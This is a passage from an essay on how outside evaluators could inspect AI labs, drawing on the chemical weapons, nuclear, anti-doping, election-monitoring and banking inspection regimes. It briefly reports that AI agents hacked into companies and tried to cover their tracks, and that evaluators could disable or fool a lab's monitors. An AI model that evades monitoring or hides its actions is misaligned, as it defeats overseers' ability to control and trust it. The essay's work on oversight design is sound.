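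At an AI lab, the equivalent of those rusty deposits might be a harmless-looking oddity in the logs that an expert on deceptive models would recognise at once. A resident team therefore needs outside specialists it can call in, and it should call them most often at the company with the best reputation, because nobody else will be looking hard there.

### What rotation costs

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons also has a seven-year limit, but it applies to employment at the organisation as a whole, because members wanted to avoid a permanent bureaucracy. Suppose a new inspector takes two years to become fully useful. If everyone leaves after seven years, two sevenths are still learning at any time, so the organisation needs 98 inspectors to have 70 fully trained ones. If they stayed for twenty years, it would need 78. Members have several times allowed exceptions for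 inspectors whose skills the organisation could not easily replace.

The nuclear commission's limit has a much smaller downside, because an inspector who leaves one plant can use the same skills at the next. AI evaluators could also reuse their skills at another lab, but they would take the first lab's secrets with them. American nuclear plants have few secrets from each other, but OpenAI would be alarmed if someone who had spent two years reading its training plans started inspecting Anthropic the following week.

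The companies would probably insist on a gap between postings. The table shows how many people an inspectorate would need to have 60 fully effective evaluators at any time, if the gap lasts six months and an evaluator needs another three months to learn how a new company works.

| Time at each company | Share of time as a fully effective evaluator | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 120 |
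| 2 years | 70% | 86 |
| 4 years | 83% | 72 |
| 7 years | 90% | 67 |

Annual rotation would take 120 people, more than three times METR's entire staff. A limit of two to four years looks more realistic. Evaluators who can't yet enter another company can train recruits or help design tests in the meantime.

### The terms METR accepted to keep companies on board

METR has been unusually frank about its need for goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms of its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored them. METR accepted significant limits in return.

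- A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, for any reason, and METR would not announce it.
- A company could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR flagged this explicitly only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- The companies received a draft a week before publication. They could comment but not veto it, and METR made minor edits in response.

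METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and in some cases left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

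METR stands by its conclusions and thinks the pilot was an excellent step forward. It didn't have to submit its reports to the companies for approval, as it had under some earlier agreements. It also says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose. This defence is reasonable because four competing companies opened their internal systems to the same outsider, and they might well have refused stricter terms.

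Careful writers cut claims they can't support, but METR had a reason to do this more strictly with criticism than with praise. If an evaluator drops ten weak criticisms and keeps ten equally weak compliments, the report can be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it is defensible. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because they don't see the claims that were cut.

A company's option to leave silently is more worrying. Suppose six companies join an assessment, and the two with the worst results leave after reading their private drafts. The public then sees four companies with tolerable results and doesn't know that two others took part. Nothing suggests that any company did this in METR's pilot, but under the pilot's terms the public wouldn't have known. Even a company that stays can use the option as leverage, since the evaluator knows it could lose the whole chapter by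 pushing too hard over one paragraph.

Terms have varied a good deal since then. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report for METR, Anthropic could still veto publication. It asked for no redactions, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback, without altering their conclusions.

Transluce has agreed that OpenAI must approve each member of its embedded team. OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but needing approval also gives an evaluator who wants to join next year's team some reason to avoid seeming difficult. OpenAI and Transluce haven't finalised the details of their follow-up in early 2027, so Transluce may be writing up the pilot while still negotiating access for the follow-up. If they had agreed on the follow-up before the pilot began, Transluce would have been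 under much less pressure.

### Friends, former colleagues and job offers

The field is small, and many evaluators know people at the companies they evaluate. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it worked out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who has lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to recuse itself under the same standard.

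Sharing an office also has benefits, since an evaluator may hear over lunch about a problem that nobody would put in an email. There is no evidence that a friendship has changed any of METR's findings. Its staff have publicly reported that they could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors, a finding the company is unlikely to have welcomed. But outsiders can't easily judge these ties, because an evaluator can document the sale of shares but can't prove that a friendship has had no influence.

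Former and future jobs are easier to deal with because they have dates. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations for leaving out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. The standard's checklist does cover whether anyone on the evaluation works for the company or a direct competitor at the same time.

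Bak-Coleman gives several examples. A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its report on the four developers, including OpenAI. Someone who had consulted for OpenAI later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman cites its own disclosures. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was accurate because that question doesn't cover job talks.

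Other professions have had longer to write conflict-of-interest rules. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. For a year after leaving government, a senior American bank examiner generally can't accept pay from a bank they recently examined. AI evaluators could adopt a similar rule, and anyone who starts job talks with a company could leave its evaluation the same day. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. Apollo Research's published conflict rules cover financial interests but not friendships or previous jobs.

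A strict ban on past ties would exclude some of the people who know the labs best. Former OpenAI researchers, for example, know where OpenAI keeps its logs and which of its reassurances to doubt. Bak-Coleman describes a compromise that two American heart associations use for panels that write medical guidelines. A panellist with a tie to a relevant company can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations affected by that tie. Similarly, a former lab employee could tell an evaluation team where to look and leave the conclusions to others.

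The same approach would help with past collaborations. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on testing training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. That makes Apollo well qualified to look for such behaviour at OpenAI. But if it has to judge a method it helped to study, someone else should check that part of the work.

### Fresh eyes from a small pool of experts

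Because there are so few experts, a resident team should not replace everyone at once. If a team of six replaces one member every four months, each person stays for two years, and the team always has someone in their first four months. The others can show the newcomer around, but they should probably wait a week or two before explaining which alarms to ignore, because the newcomer's questions about those alarms are useful.

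The Florida results suggest that even four months may be too long for an inspector to stay fresh. Short visits by people who don't work at the company would help more. A lab needs unannounced team visits anyway to preserve surprise, and these could also bring in fresh observers. The visitors shouldn't all come from the same few AI safety groups. A bank examiner or an aviation accident investigator might naively ask who approved an exception and realize that the answer makes no sense, while a resident who has heard it before may no longer notice.

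For the most important conclusions, a resident could work with an evaluator from a different organisation who is new to the company. Each would write down their own conclusion before the two discussed it. For example, if the resident thinks monitoring covers every agent in use and the newcomer thinks it doesn't, they can go back to the evidence together and publish any disagreement that remains. This roughly doubles the work, so it suits only two or three questions in each assessment.

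Separating the people who gather evidence from those who judge it takes few extra staff. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve moved much of the authority over the largest banks from New York to a committee in Washington. At an AI lab, residents could collect evidence and propose findings, and colleagues who had never worked there could decide the final wording. This would make it easier for residents to stay on friendly terms with the engineers. Moving decisions off-site doesn't guarantee action, though. The Federal Reserve was slow to act on problems at Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed in 2023.

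Outside reviewers need to see the evidence, but they often can't. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues against relying on such opaque judgement, because the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

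The lack of settled methods also makes familiarity between inspectors and staff more dangerous in an AI lab than in a restaurant. A restaurant inspector who is friendly with the staff still has to check the refrigerator against a legal temperature limit, but a friendly AI evaluator may have to decide whether a worrying transcript is "concerning" or merely "notable", and could choose either word in good faith.

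A reviewer doesn't need to be an AI expert to check for this softening. An evaluator could keep every draft and list each criticism it dropped or weakened, with the reason. Someone with no ties to the company, perhaps a retired judge or a financial auditor, would sign a confidentiality agreement and read the list. If the evaluator had dropped 30 criticisms, the reviewer could report that 26 lacked evidence and that the evaluator seemed to have dropped the other four to avoid an argument. The review would take a few days for each assessment and wouldn't require any of the scarce AI experts.

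## Protecting evidence, trade secrets and informants

An inspector who finds evidence has to protect it, because somebody may alter it before anyone else sees it. The inspector has probably also seen trade secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection, and may have found the evidence with the help of an employee whose job is now at risk. Inspectorates have often taken these problems seriously only after a disaster.

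### How the Sochi laboratory swapped samples

An athlete's urine sample goes into two glass bottles, A and B. The laboratory tests the A bottle and keeps B sealed in case the athlete demands a second test after a positive result. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the bottles carried numbers instead of names, and their caps were supposedly impossible to remove without breaking. WADA had accredited the laboratory, and foreign experts worked there during the Games.

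Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the laboratory, later described how he and the FSB, Russia's security service, got round all of this.

1. Months before the Games, athletes on the doping programme supplied clean urine, which officials froze and stored.
2. After a test in Sochi, the athlete photographed the form showing the bottle numbers and sent it to an official, so Rodchenkov's team knew which bottles to look for.
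3. At night, a colleague passed both bottles through a hole in the wall, from the secure part of the laboratory into an ordinary room next door.
4. An FSB officer took the bottles away and brought them back open, with their caps intact.
5. The team replaced the urine with the athlete's clean urine, adding salt or water to match the density written on the form. The resealed bottles were back in place by morning.

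Rodchenkov said they replaced as many as 100 samples. The FSB's method left scratches inside the caps, but nobody had a reason to examine the caps under a microscope. Accreditation tests whether a laboratory can do the chemistry, which these chemists did very well. The B bottle, which protects athletes against a laboratory's mistakes, offered no protection against the laboratory's director because he had both bottles in his building.

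The scheme came to light because Rodchenkov fled to the United States and told the New York Times about it in May 2016. WADA asked Richard McLaren to investigate. By then the bottles were in long-term storage in Lausanne, Switzerland. They had arrived too late to prevent the swaps, but storing them abroad preserved the evidence for McLaren's experts to examine. The experts found the scratches, salt levels that no human body produces, and male DNA in samples from two women ice hockey players.

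That evidence proved the scheme better than it proved what each athlete had done. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared, for lack of evidence, 28 of 39 Russian athletes who had appealed. Their original urine might have settled the matter, but it had been thrown away four years earlier.

### Keeping a second copy out of reach

A chain of custody is a record of who held a piece of evidence at every moment, kept to show that nobody altered it. At Sochi, the people who swapped the samples also produced the paperwork, which was in order. A chain of custody is convincing only if someone outside the inspected party's control holds part of the evidence.

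Chemical weapons inspectors do this by dividing a sample among more parties. The inspected state may keep one portion, and others go to at least two laboratories in different countries, along with control samples whose contents the inspectorate knows. To fake the result, someone would have to corrupt the laboratories or tamper with the sample before the inspectors split it.

Nuclear inspectors rely on seals when they can't take the material away. Before using one common type of seal, the IAEA photographs random scratches inside its metal cap. An inspector later brings the seal back to Vienna, where colleagues must compare it with the photograph for it to be useful. The host could perhaps open the seal but would struggle to copy the scratches.

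Asking the inspected party to preserve evidence is a much weaker safeguard. In December 2014 WADA told Rodchenkov's Moscow laboratory to keep its stored samples, but Rodchenkov destroyed 1,417 of them shortly before WADA's team arrived.

The same laboratory is also the best example of why inspectors should hold a copy. In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the laboratory's database. Russia handed over its version in January 2019, and investigators compared the two. Somebody had deleted signs of positive tests and planted messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist, and had made some of these changes only weeks before the handover. Without the whistleblower's copy, WADA would have found the tampering much harder to prove.

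### American spies among Iraq's inspectors

UNSCOM, the UN commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, had few staff of its own. Governments lent it experts and went on paying them. It also relied on intelligence, mostly from the United States, to decide where to look. From 1996 its inspectors listened in on Iraqi radio traffic to catch officials moving material.

This arrangement gave American agencies an opportunity to spy. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged that spies had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams. That March, the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, and UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about it.

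Iraq had been obstructing inspectors since 1991, so spying can't explain all of its behaviour. But the revelations came just after American and British aircraft bombed the country in December 1998, and they confirmed what Iraq had been saying. Russia and other members of the Security Council no longer wanted UNSCOM to go back, and it never did. The Council replaced it a year later. For almost four years, no UN inspectors searched Iraq for chemical or biological weapons.

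UNSCOM's replacement, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, welcomed tips from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return. The hiring rule lost UNMOVIC some experience, because several of UNSCOM's best people worked for governments. When inspections resumed in November 2002, Iraq generally gave inspectors prompt access, and UNMOVIC made more than 700 inspections in under four months. The new staffing rules explain only part of this cooperation, because an American army was gathering on Iraq's border at the time.

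Inspectors on a UN contract can still spy, but they have no second employer who could openly ask them for a report. Evaluators at AI labs should likewise not work for a government or a rival company. If an evaluator finds a security hole at OpenAI and tells an intelligence agency before telling OpenAI, labs won't want evaluators again.

### How chemical weapons inspectors leave secrets covered

Chemical companies have recipes they want to keep secret, and some military sites have secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects such secrets through managed access, as the Additional Protocol does in nuclear inspections. The procedure is most detailed for challenge inspections, which have so far taken place only as exercises.

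1. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country. The accusing state has drawn a boundary around the suspected site, and the host may propose a different one.
2. While they negotiate, the team can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave.
3. The host explains the site and says which areas are sensitive. It must let the team inside the boundary within 108 hours of its arrival in the country.
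4. The host may put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to the substances the treaty lists and their breakdown products.
5. For sensitive buildings, the host may ask the team to choose some at random instead of entering all of them, or in exceptional cases admit a single inspector.
6. If the host keeps something covered, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the thing has nothing to do with a violation.

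Suppose chemical weapons inspectors want to know what is under a tarpaulin, and the host says it's a radar. The inspectors could measure it, lift one corner, or wipe the floor beside it and test the sample for nerve agent. They can settle the question about chemical weapons without learning how the radar works.

The burden in the last step keeps hosts from using managed access simply to hide things. Under the treaty, a host that claims secrecy must still meet that burden.

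The inspectors' portable analyser has a blinded mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only matches, so inspectors don't see a company's unrelated recipe. But an instrument that checks only for listed chemicals misses unlisted ones. The Novichok nerve agents, one of which poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, were not on the treaty's lists until 2020.

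The schedule would also need to change for AI. A wait of four and a half days is tolerable when the evidence is a contaminated reactor vessel, but an AI lab could alter its logs within minutes.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Much of what inspectors learn comes from employees, who have more to lose than the inspectors do. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. They were Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

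OpenAI called the three fired safety researchers' conduct a breach of trust. It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). But OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what they did, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

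Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe what they did as normal work. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that he was coordinating commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable, with senior support, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang still had access to an executive's inbox from earlier recruiting work. She had asked for that access to be removed, and opened a sensitive email by accident. She says she reported this within minutes.

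Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has presumably seen messages that the public hasn't, and the three have reputations to defend. OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Redwood had investigated the Hugging Face attack alongside METR. Disappearing messages can protect a source, but they also delete the record that could prove the source gave away no secrets.

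If OpenAI's account is correct, employees can safely talk to evaluators as long as they follow the rules on sensitive information. But they can't learn from this case what those rules forbid, because the company hasn't said what broke them. If the three are right, even someone whose job is to talk to evaluators can lose it over how they do so. An employee who doesn't know which account to believe will probably say less to evaluators.

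Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader strongly agreed with their recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak and colleagues had also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR. That has not happened, since OpenAI named METR as one of its assessors in November.

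According to a letter from twenty House Democrats that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An outside evaluator whom either employee trusted might have heard the warning early enough to make a difference.

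### A rule against gagging informants

American law gives whistleblowers at AI companies little protection (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Most private-sector rules protect people who report a violation of the law, and a dangerous AI model may not violate any. California's SB 53 does cover safety risks, but only those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill, would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

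SB 53 and Grassley's bill mainly protect employees who report to government or to the right people inside the company. METR is neither, so an employee who confides in a METR team at a lab would probably have to rely on the company's goodwill.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and sends examiners into investment firms, has a rule that AI laws could copy. Since 2011 it has forbidden anyone to impede a person from contacting its staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be fired if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' permission. The SEC knew of nobody the statement had silenced, but it still fined KBR $130,000 and had it change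 the wording.

That statement resembles OpenAI's limit on Apollo Research's conversations with employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo isn't a regulator, so the SEC's reasoning doesn't apply directly, but the limit would affect a nervous employee in much the same way.

There is decent evidence that the SEC's programme works. It received about 3,000 tips in 2012 and more than 18,000 in 2023. By 2022, cases that relied on whistleblowers' information had led to more than $6 billion in penalties and repayments. Andrew Call and colleagues found in 2018 that cases of financial misreporting with a whistleblower ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, though whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in the worst cases. The programme also pays successful informants 10% to 30% of the money collected, so the ban on gagging can't explain all of these results. The ban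 hasn't stopped companies from trying to gag people. In 2024 a unit of JPMorgan Chase paid $18 million over agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC.

The rule doesn't solve the problem of proving why a company fired someone. Under American mine safety law, if a miner's complaint of retaliation isn't frivolous, the government can have the miner reinstated until the case is decided. An AI law could at least keep an informant on full pay during that time, since a lab may have fair reasons not to restore access to its secrets.

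Evaluators can protect informants without any new law. If an evaluator interviews one engineer and asks for that engineer's logs the next day, everybody will guess who talked. Guessing is much harder if the evaluator interviews 40 people in private, some drawn at random, and then asks ten teams for the same kind of log. The evaluator can also look for independent evidence of what the informant described, so that the finding can be supported without naming the informant.

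### Whether inspection gives away trade secrets

Companies and governments have opposed inspections, sometimes successfully, by arguing that they would expose secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that visits would put confidential business information at risk without catching cheats. The convention still has no inspectorate.

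For AI, the sharpest dispute is over whole-lab inspection, a proposal for American and Chinese inspectors to work inside each other's leading companies. Sceptics argue that neither country would accept monitoring that leaked its trade secrets, and that reliable technology for checking AI work without seeing it is years away. AI Frontiers replies that little is left to protect, because employees move between labs, publish research and post breakthroughs on the company Slack. It adds that a state can also bribe or coerce insiders, hack networks and plant spyware in hardware.

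This is a good argument that secrets leak, but a weaker one that inspection does no harm. If China can steal half of a company's training methods each year, it still gets them about nine months late and with some risk of getting caught. Inspectors who can read the code and internal messages would get nearly all of them within a week. The company that is ahead would lose more than the one behind, so mutual inspection wouldn't be an even exchange. Inspectors might also notice weak points that make later theft easier.

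Harack, Trager and colleagues take the fear more seriously in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. One of their schemes would put special verification hardware in data centres and run the agreed sensitive checks in a separate data centre that both sides have verified, without revealing the underlying data. They think this could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort. That may be soon enough for a treaty, but evaluators already at work can't use it yet.

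Inspections are easier to arrange when the evaluators come from the company's own country, because they aren't a rival's staff and a court can punish a leak. The main dangers are that an evaluator later joins a competitor, or that a thief steals the secrets from the evaluator instead of the lab.

METR described its precautions in February 2026. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its output. Staff practise answering awkward questions and know that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal a secret. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets regular feedback from outside experts.

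These are sensible rules, and better than many small organisations have. But they didn't stop someone from stealing METR's access key the next month, and the theft went unnoticed for weeks. The thief seems to have wanted free computing, and there is no sign that any lab's secrets leaked. Still, a lab could reasonably ask how long METR would take to notice a more careful spy. A lab's secrets are safest if the evaluator never takes them out of the building.

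### Managed access for code, model weights and logs

Inspectors need only a small part of an AI lab's secrets to answer most questions about it. Although the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, are the most valuable thing to steal, they are among the least useful things for an inspector to take away.

| Evidence | What inspectors could see on site | What could stay covered | What they could hold elsewhere |
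|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Files relevant to the rule, plus files they pick at random | Unrelated methods | Fingerprints of the files and written notes |
| Model weights | Tests on the lab's own machines | The numbers themselves | A fingerprint of each saved model |
| Agents' logs | Flagged logs and a random sample | Customers' names and unrelated research | Daily fingerprints and encrypted copies of serious incidents |
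| Changes to monitoring and access | All of them | Passwords | A full copy, updated automatically |

Suppose a lab has promised not to train a model to hide its reasoning. To check the code, an inspector needs to see how the training system awards points, but not the design of the model or the source of its data. She could work at the lab on a computer that can't copy or send files. If the lab blacks out 30 lines, it has to show in another way that they don't matter, for example by letting her change those lines and see whether the points change. She should choose some of the files herself, because otherwise the lab could show her only files it had prepared for the inspection.

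Inspectors need to know that the model they tested is the one in use, and a cryptographic hash can establish this without their taking the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes, computed from a file of any size. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash. Inspectors record the hash of the model they tested, then have it computed again on a few working machines picked at random. Nobody can rebuild the model from its hash. But inspectors have to watch the computation or use software they trust, because a dishonest lab could send them the hash they expect.

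Scientists who study a model's internal workings need more than this, but they too can work on the lab's machines.

Logs are the hardest to cover, because a conversation between an agent and an engineer may contain a customer's data, a new training idea and a sign of misconduct in the same paragraph. Like the chemical inspectors' blinded analyser, a program inside the lab could check every log and show inspectors only those that match agreed kinds of misconduct, with names removed. Like the analyser, it would miss anything outside the agreed list, so inspectors would still need to read a random sample of complete logs on site, and the lab would have to accept that they would see a few secrets.

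### What to copy and keep elsewhere

Inspectors at Sochi had to worry about one dishonest party, but inspectors at an AI lab may have to worry about two, because the lab's own agents may also alter the evidence. NPR reported that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies during the summer of 2026 and tried to cover their tracks. A lab that wants to know what its agents did therefore has its own reason to keep records where neither its staff nor its agents can change them.

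The cheapest protection is a daily hash, a short fingerprint of the day's logs that the lab computes at midnight and sends to the inspectorate. A year of hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes and reveals nothing about what the logs contain. If inspectors ask in September for the logs of March 3, they can compute the hash again and compare it with the original. If anybody has changed even one word, the two hashes won't match.

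A hash can't recover a deleted log or show that a log was accurate to begin with. A lab could also leave an embarrassing agent out of the logs. Inspectors can test for that by running a few harmless agents they choose themselves and checking that each one appears in that day's logs.

The inspectorate needs a full copy of the most important evidence, including the record of every change to monitoring, the list of training runs, and everything connected with a serious incident. Saved models are too valuable to send out, so the lab could keep them in sealed storage that it can't open alone. Interview notes should never be on the lab's computers, because they could identify an informant.

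Encryption can make copies kept outside the lab less alarming. Suppose the lab, the inspectorate and a court-appointed custodian each hold one of three keys, and any two keys can open the file. The inspectorate can then read the file only if the lab or the custodian agrees, and the lab can't block access that the custodian approves. A thief who breaks into the inspectorate gets only encrypted files and one key, which can't open them by itself.

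## Reporting the findings and acting on them

Even well-preserved evidence changes nothing until inspectors report what it shows and somebody with the power to act does so. Suppose an inspector examines a dam carefully and finds that a floodgate won't open. If she reports only that the gate "needs maintenance", which is true, the owner may leave the repair until next year. Even if she reports that the gate won't open, the owner may file the report and do nothing.

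### Why election monitors endorse bad elections

Election monitors have little power beyond their verdict, so a softened verdict wastes most of the mission. Judith Kelley, a political scientist at Duke University, analysed 591 monitoring missions in *D-Minus Elections* (2009) to see what the verdicts depended on. Monitors did criticise worse elections more often. But among elections with similar problems, they were more likely to give an endorsement when:

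- their member states or donors had reasons to stay friendly with the government
- the election was an improvement for that country
- there had been violence before the vote, perhaps because monitors feared that a harsh verdict would set off more
- the problems were subtle, such as unfair election laws, rather than blatant cheating.

Kelley also found that intergovernmental organisations were more reluctant to criticise than charities. These are correlations, and anyone doing such a study has to judge how bad each election was from other people's reports, which have their own biases.

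Some monitors soften their findings for decent reasons, such as a fear that calling an election stolen will cause riots. But readers who want to know whether officials counted the votes honestly then can't separate what the monitors found from their guesses about riots. Monitors would do better to publish the facts in full and leave the consequences to diplomats. An AI evaluator who fears that a harsh report will end a company's cooperation is in much the same position.

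### Observers who drown out the critics

Observers disagreed sharply about Azerbaijan's presidential election of October 2013. Visiting European parliamentarians praised it, including some from an assembly whose members Azerbaijan had been courting with gifts, while the OSCE's election office rated most of the counts it watched as bad or very bad. Another reason for doubt was that the election commission's smartphone app had published results the day before the vote, with President Ilham Aliyev far ahead. The app's maker said this was a test.

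The European Stability Initiative counted about fifty foreign observer groups at that election and found the OSCE's office almost alone in criticising it. Two weeks later, the European Parliament passed a resolution regretting that the election had fallen short of OSCE standards. This contradicted the Parliament's own delegation, but Azerbaijan had already received favourable headlines.

Some governments now routinely invite friendly election observers alongside the critical ones. In 2013 the political scientists Christopher Walker and Alexander Cooley called the friendly ones "zombie" monitors. In a well-known early case, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics, called Ukraine's November 2004 presidential runoff legitimate. The OSCE's observers reported serious fraud, and Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the result.

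Friendly observers can obscure criticism without rebutting it. If 49 groups praise an election and one condemns it, a state broadcaster can truthfully report that nearly all observers were satisfied. An AI company could do something similar even if all its evaluators were honest. Suppose four evaluators study narrow questions and find nothing alarming, while a fifth finds that nobody is monitoring the company's strongest agents. The company could then say that "four of five independent assessments raised no serious concerns," which would be accurate but badly misleading. A company that publicly mentions any outside assessment should therefore have to list all of them, with the question each one addressed and the evaluator's own summary.

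### Violations that nobody writes down

Findings can also disappear before anyone drafts a report. Many American cities make restaurants display a letter grade based on their last health inspection. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). In San Diego nearly every restaurant got an A. In New York a good score did little to predict how clean the same restaurant would be at its next inspection.

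Ho's data can't show what any inspector saw and left out, and San Diego's kitchens may be clean. But inspectors have reasons to leave violations out. If one more violation would take away a restaurant's A, the owner will argue, and the inspector may have to come back or defend the citation at a hearing. If the cook puts the chicken back in the refrigerator while the inspector watches, writing it down can feel petty.

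The model inspection form that the FDA offers to local health departments has two boxes beside each violation, one for "corrected on-site" and one for "repeat". If a cook moves chicken off the counter during an inspection, the inspector can credit the correction and still record the violation, so the next inspector can see it. AI evaluators' forms should have the same two boxes. If an evaluator asks about a monitor that isn't running and an engineer turns it on five minutes later, the evaluator should record both the fault and the correction.

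### Boar's Head and the 69 written violations

In the year to early August 2024, inspectors at the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, filed 69 reports of violations, more than one a week. They described mould, insects, dripping condensation and blood on the floor. The inspectors were state employees working on USDA's behalf under a cooperative agreement. Two years earlier, federal reviewers had found deficiencies at the plant that they described as an imminent threat.

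That summer, a listeria outbreak from the plant's liverwurst made 61 people ill, ten of whom died. Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat, closed the plant and stopped making liverwurst altogether.

USDA could stop production at any time by withdrawing its inspectors, and did so at the end of July 2024, after people had died. In a review published in January 2025, it blamed poor sanitation at the plant. It also broadened its testing for listeria and promised closer supervision of state inspectors.

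Whether 69 reports should have closed the plant depends on how many reports other large meat plants collect without making anyone sick. Mould and puddles don't prove that listeria is present, either. The stronger criticism is that the same problems kept coming back. A plant can answer each report by wiping a ceiling or patching a floor, and an inspector who looks at each answer separately will find it acceptable. Somebody with the authority to stop the line has to ask why the ceiling is dripping again.

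### Silicon Valley Bank's open findings

The Federal Reserve's supervisors also saw much of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies. The Fed's own review, published in April 2023, describes roughly this sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issued six findings about how the bank would raise cash in a crisis |
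| May 2022 | They issued three more, about its governance and risk management |
| August 2022 | They downgraded the bank and began preparing a formal agreement to make it fix the problems |
| November 2022 | They told the bank that its modelling of interest rate risk was unreliable |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank failed, with the agreement still unfinished and 31 findings open, about three times as many as similar banks had |

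The review concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was and did not do enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, so they kept collecting evidence. Michael Barr, who led the review, had joined the Fed only in July 2022, so he had an interest in blaming a culture that predated him. But Congress's auditors, who had no such interest, also found that supervisors had been slow to escalate.

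Supervisors took 16 months to get from the first of these findings to an unfinished agreement. An AI company changes far more in that time than a bank does. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models at twice the earlier rate, it would now make as much progress in 16 months as it used to make in 32.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is the fullest example so far of what an outside team can learn inside an AI lab and how much of it reaches the public.

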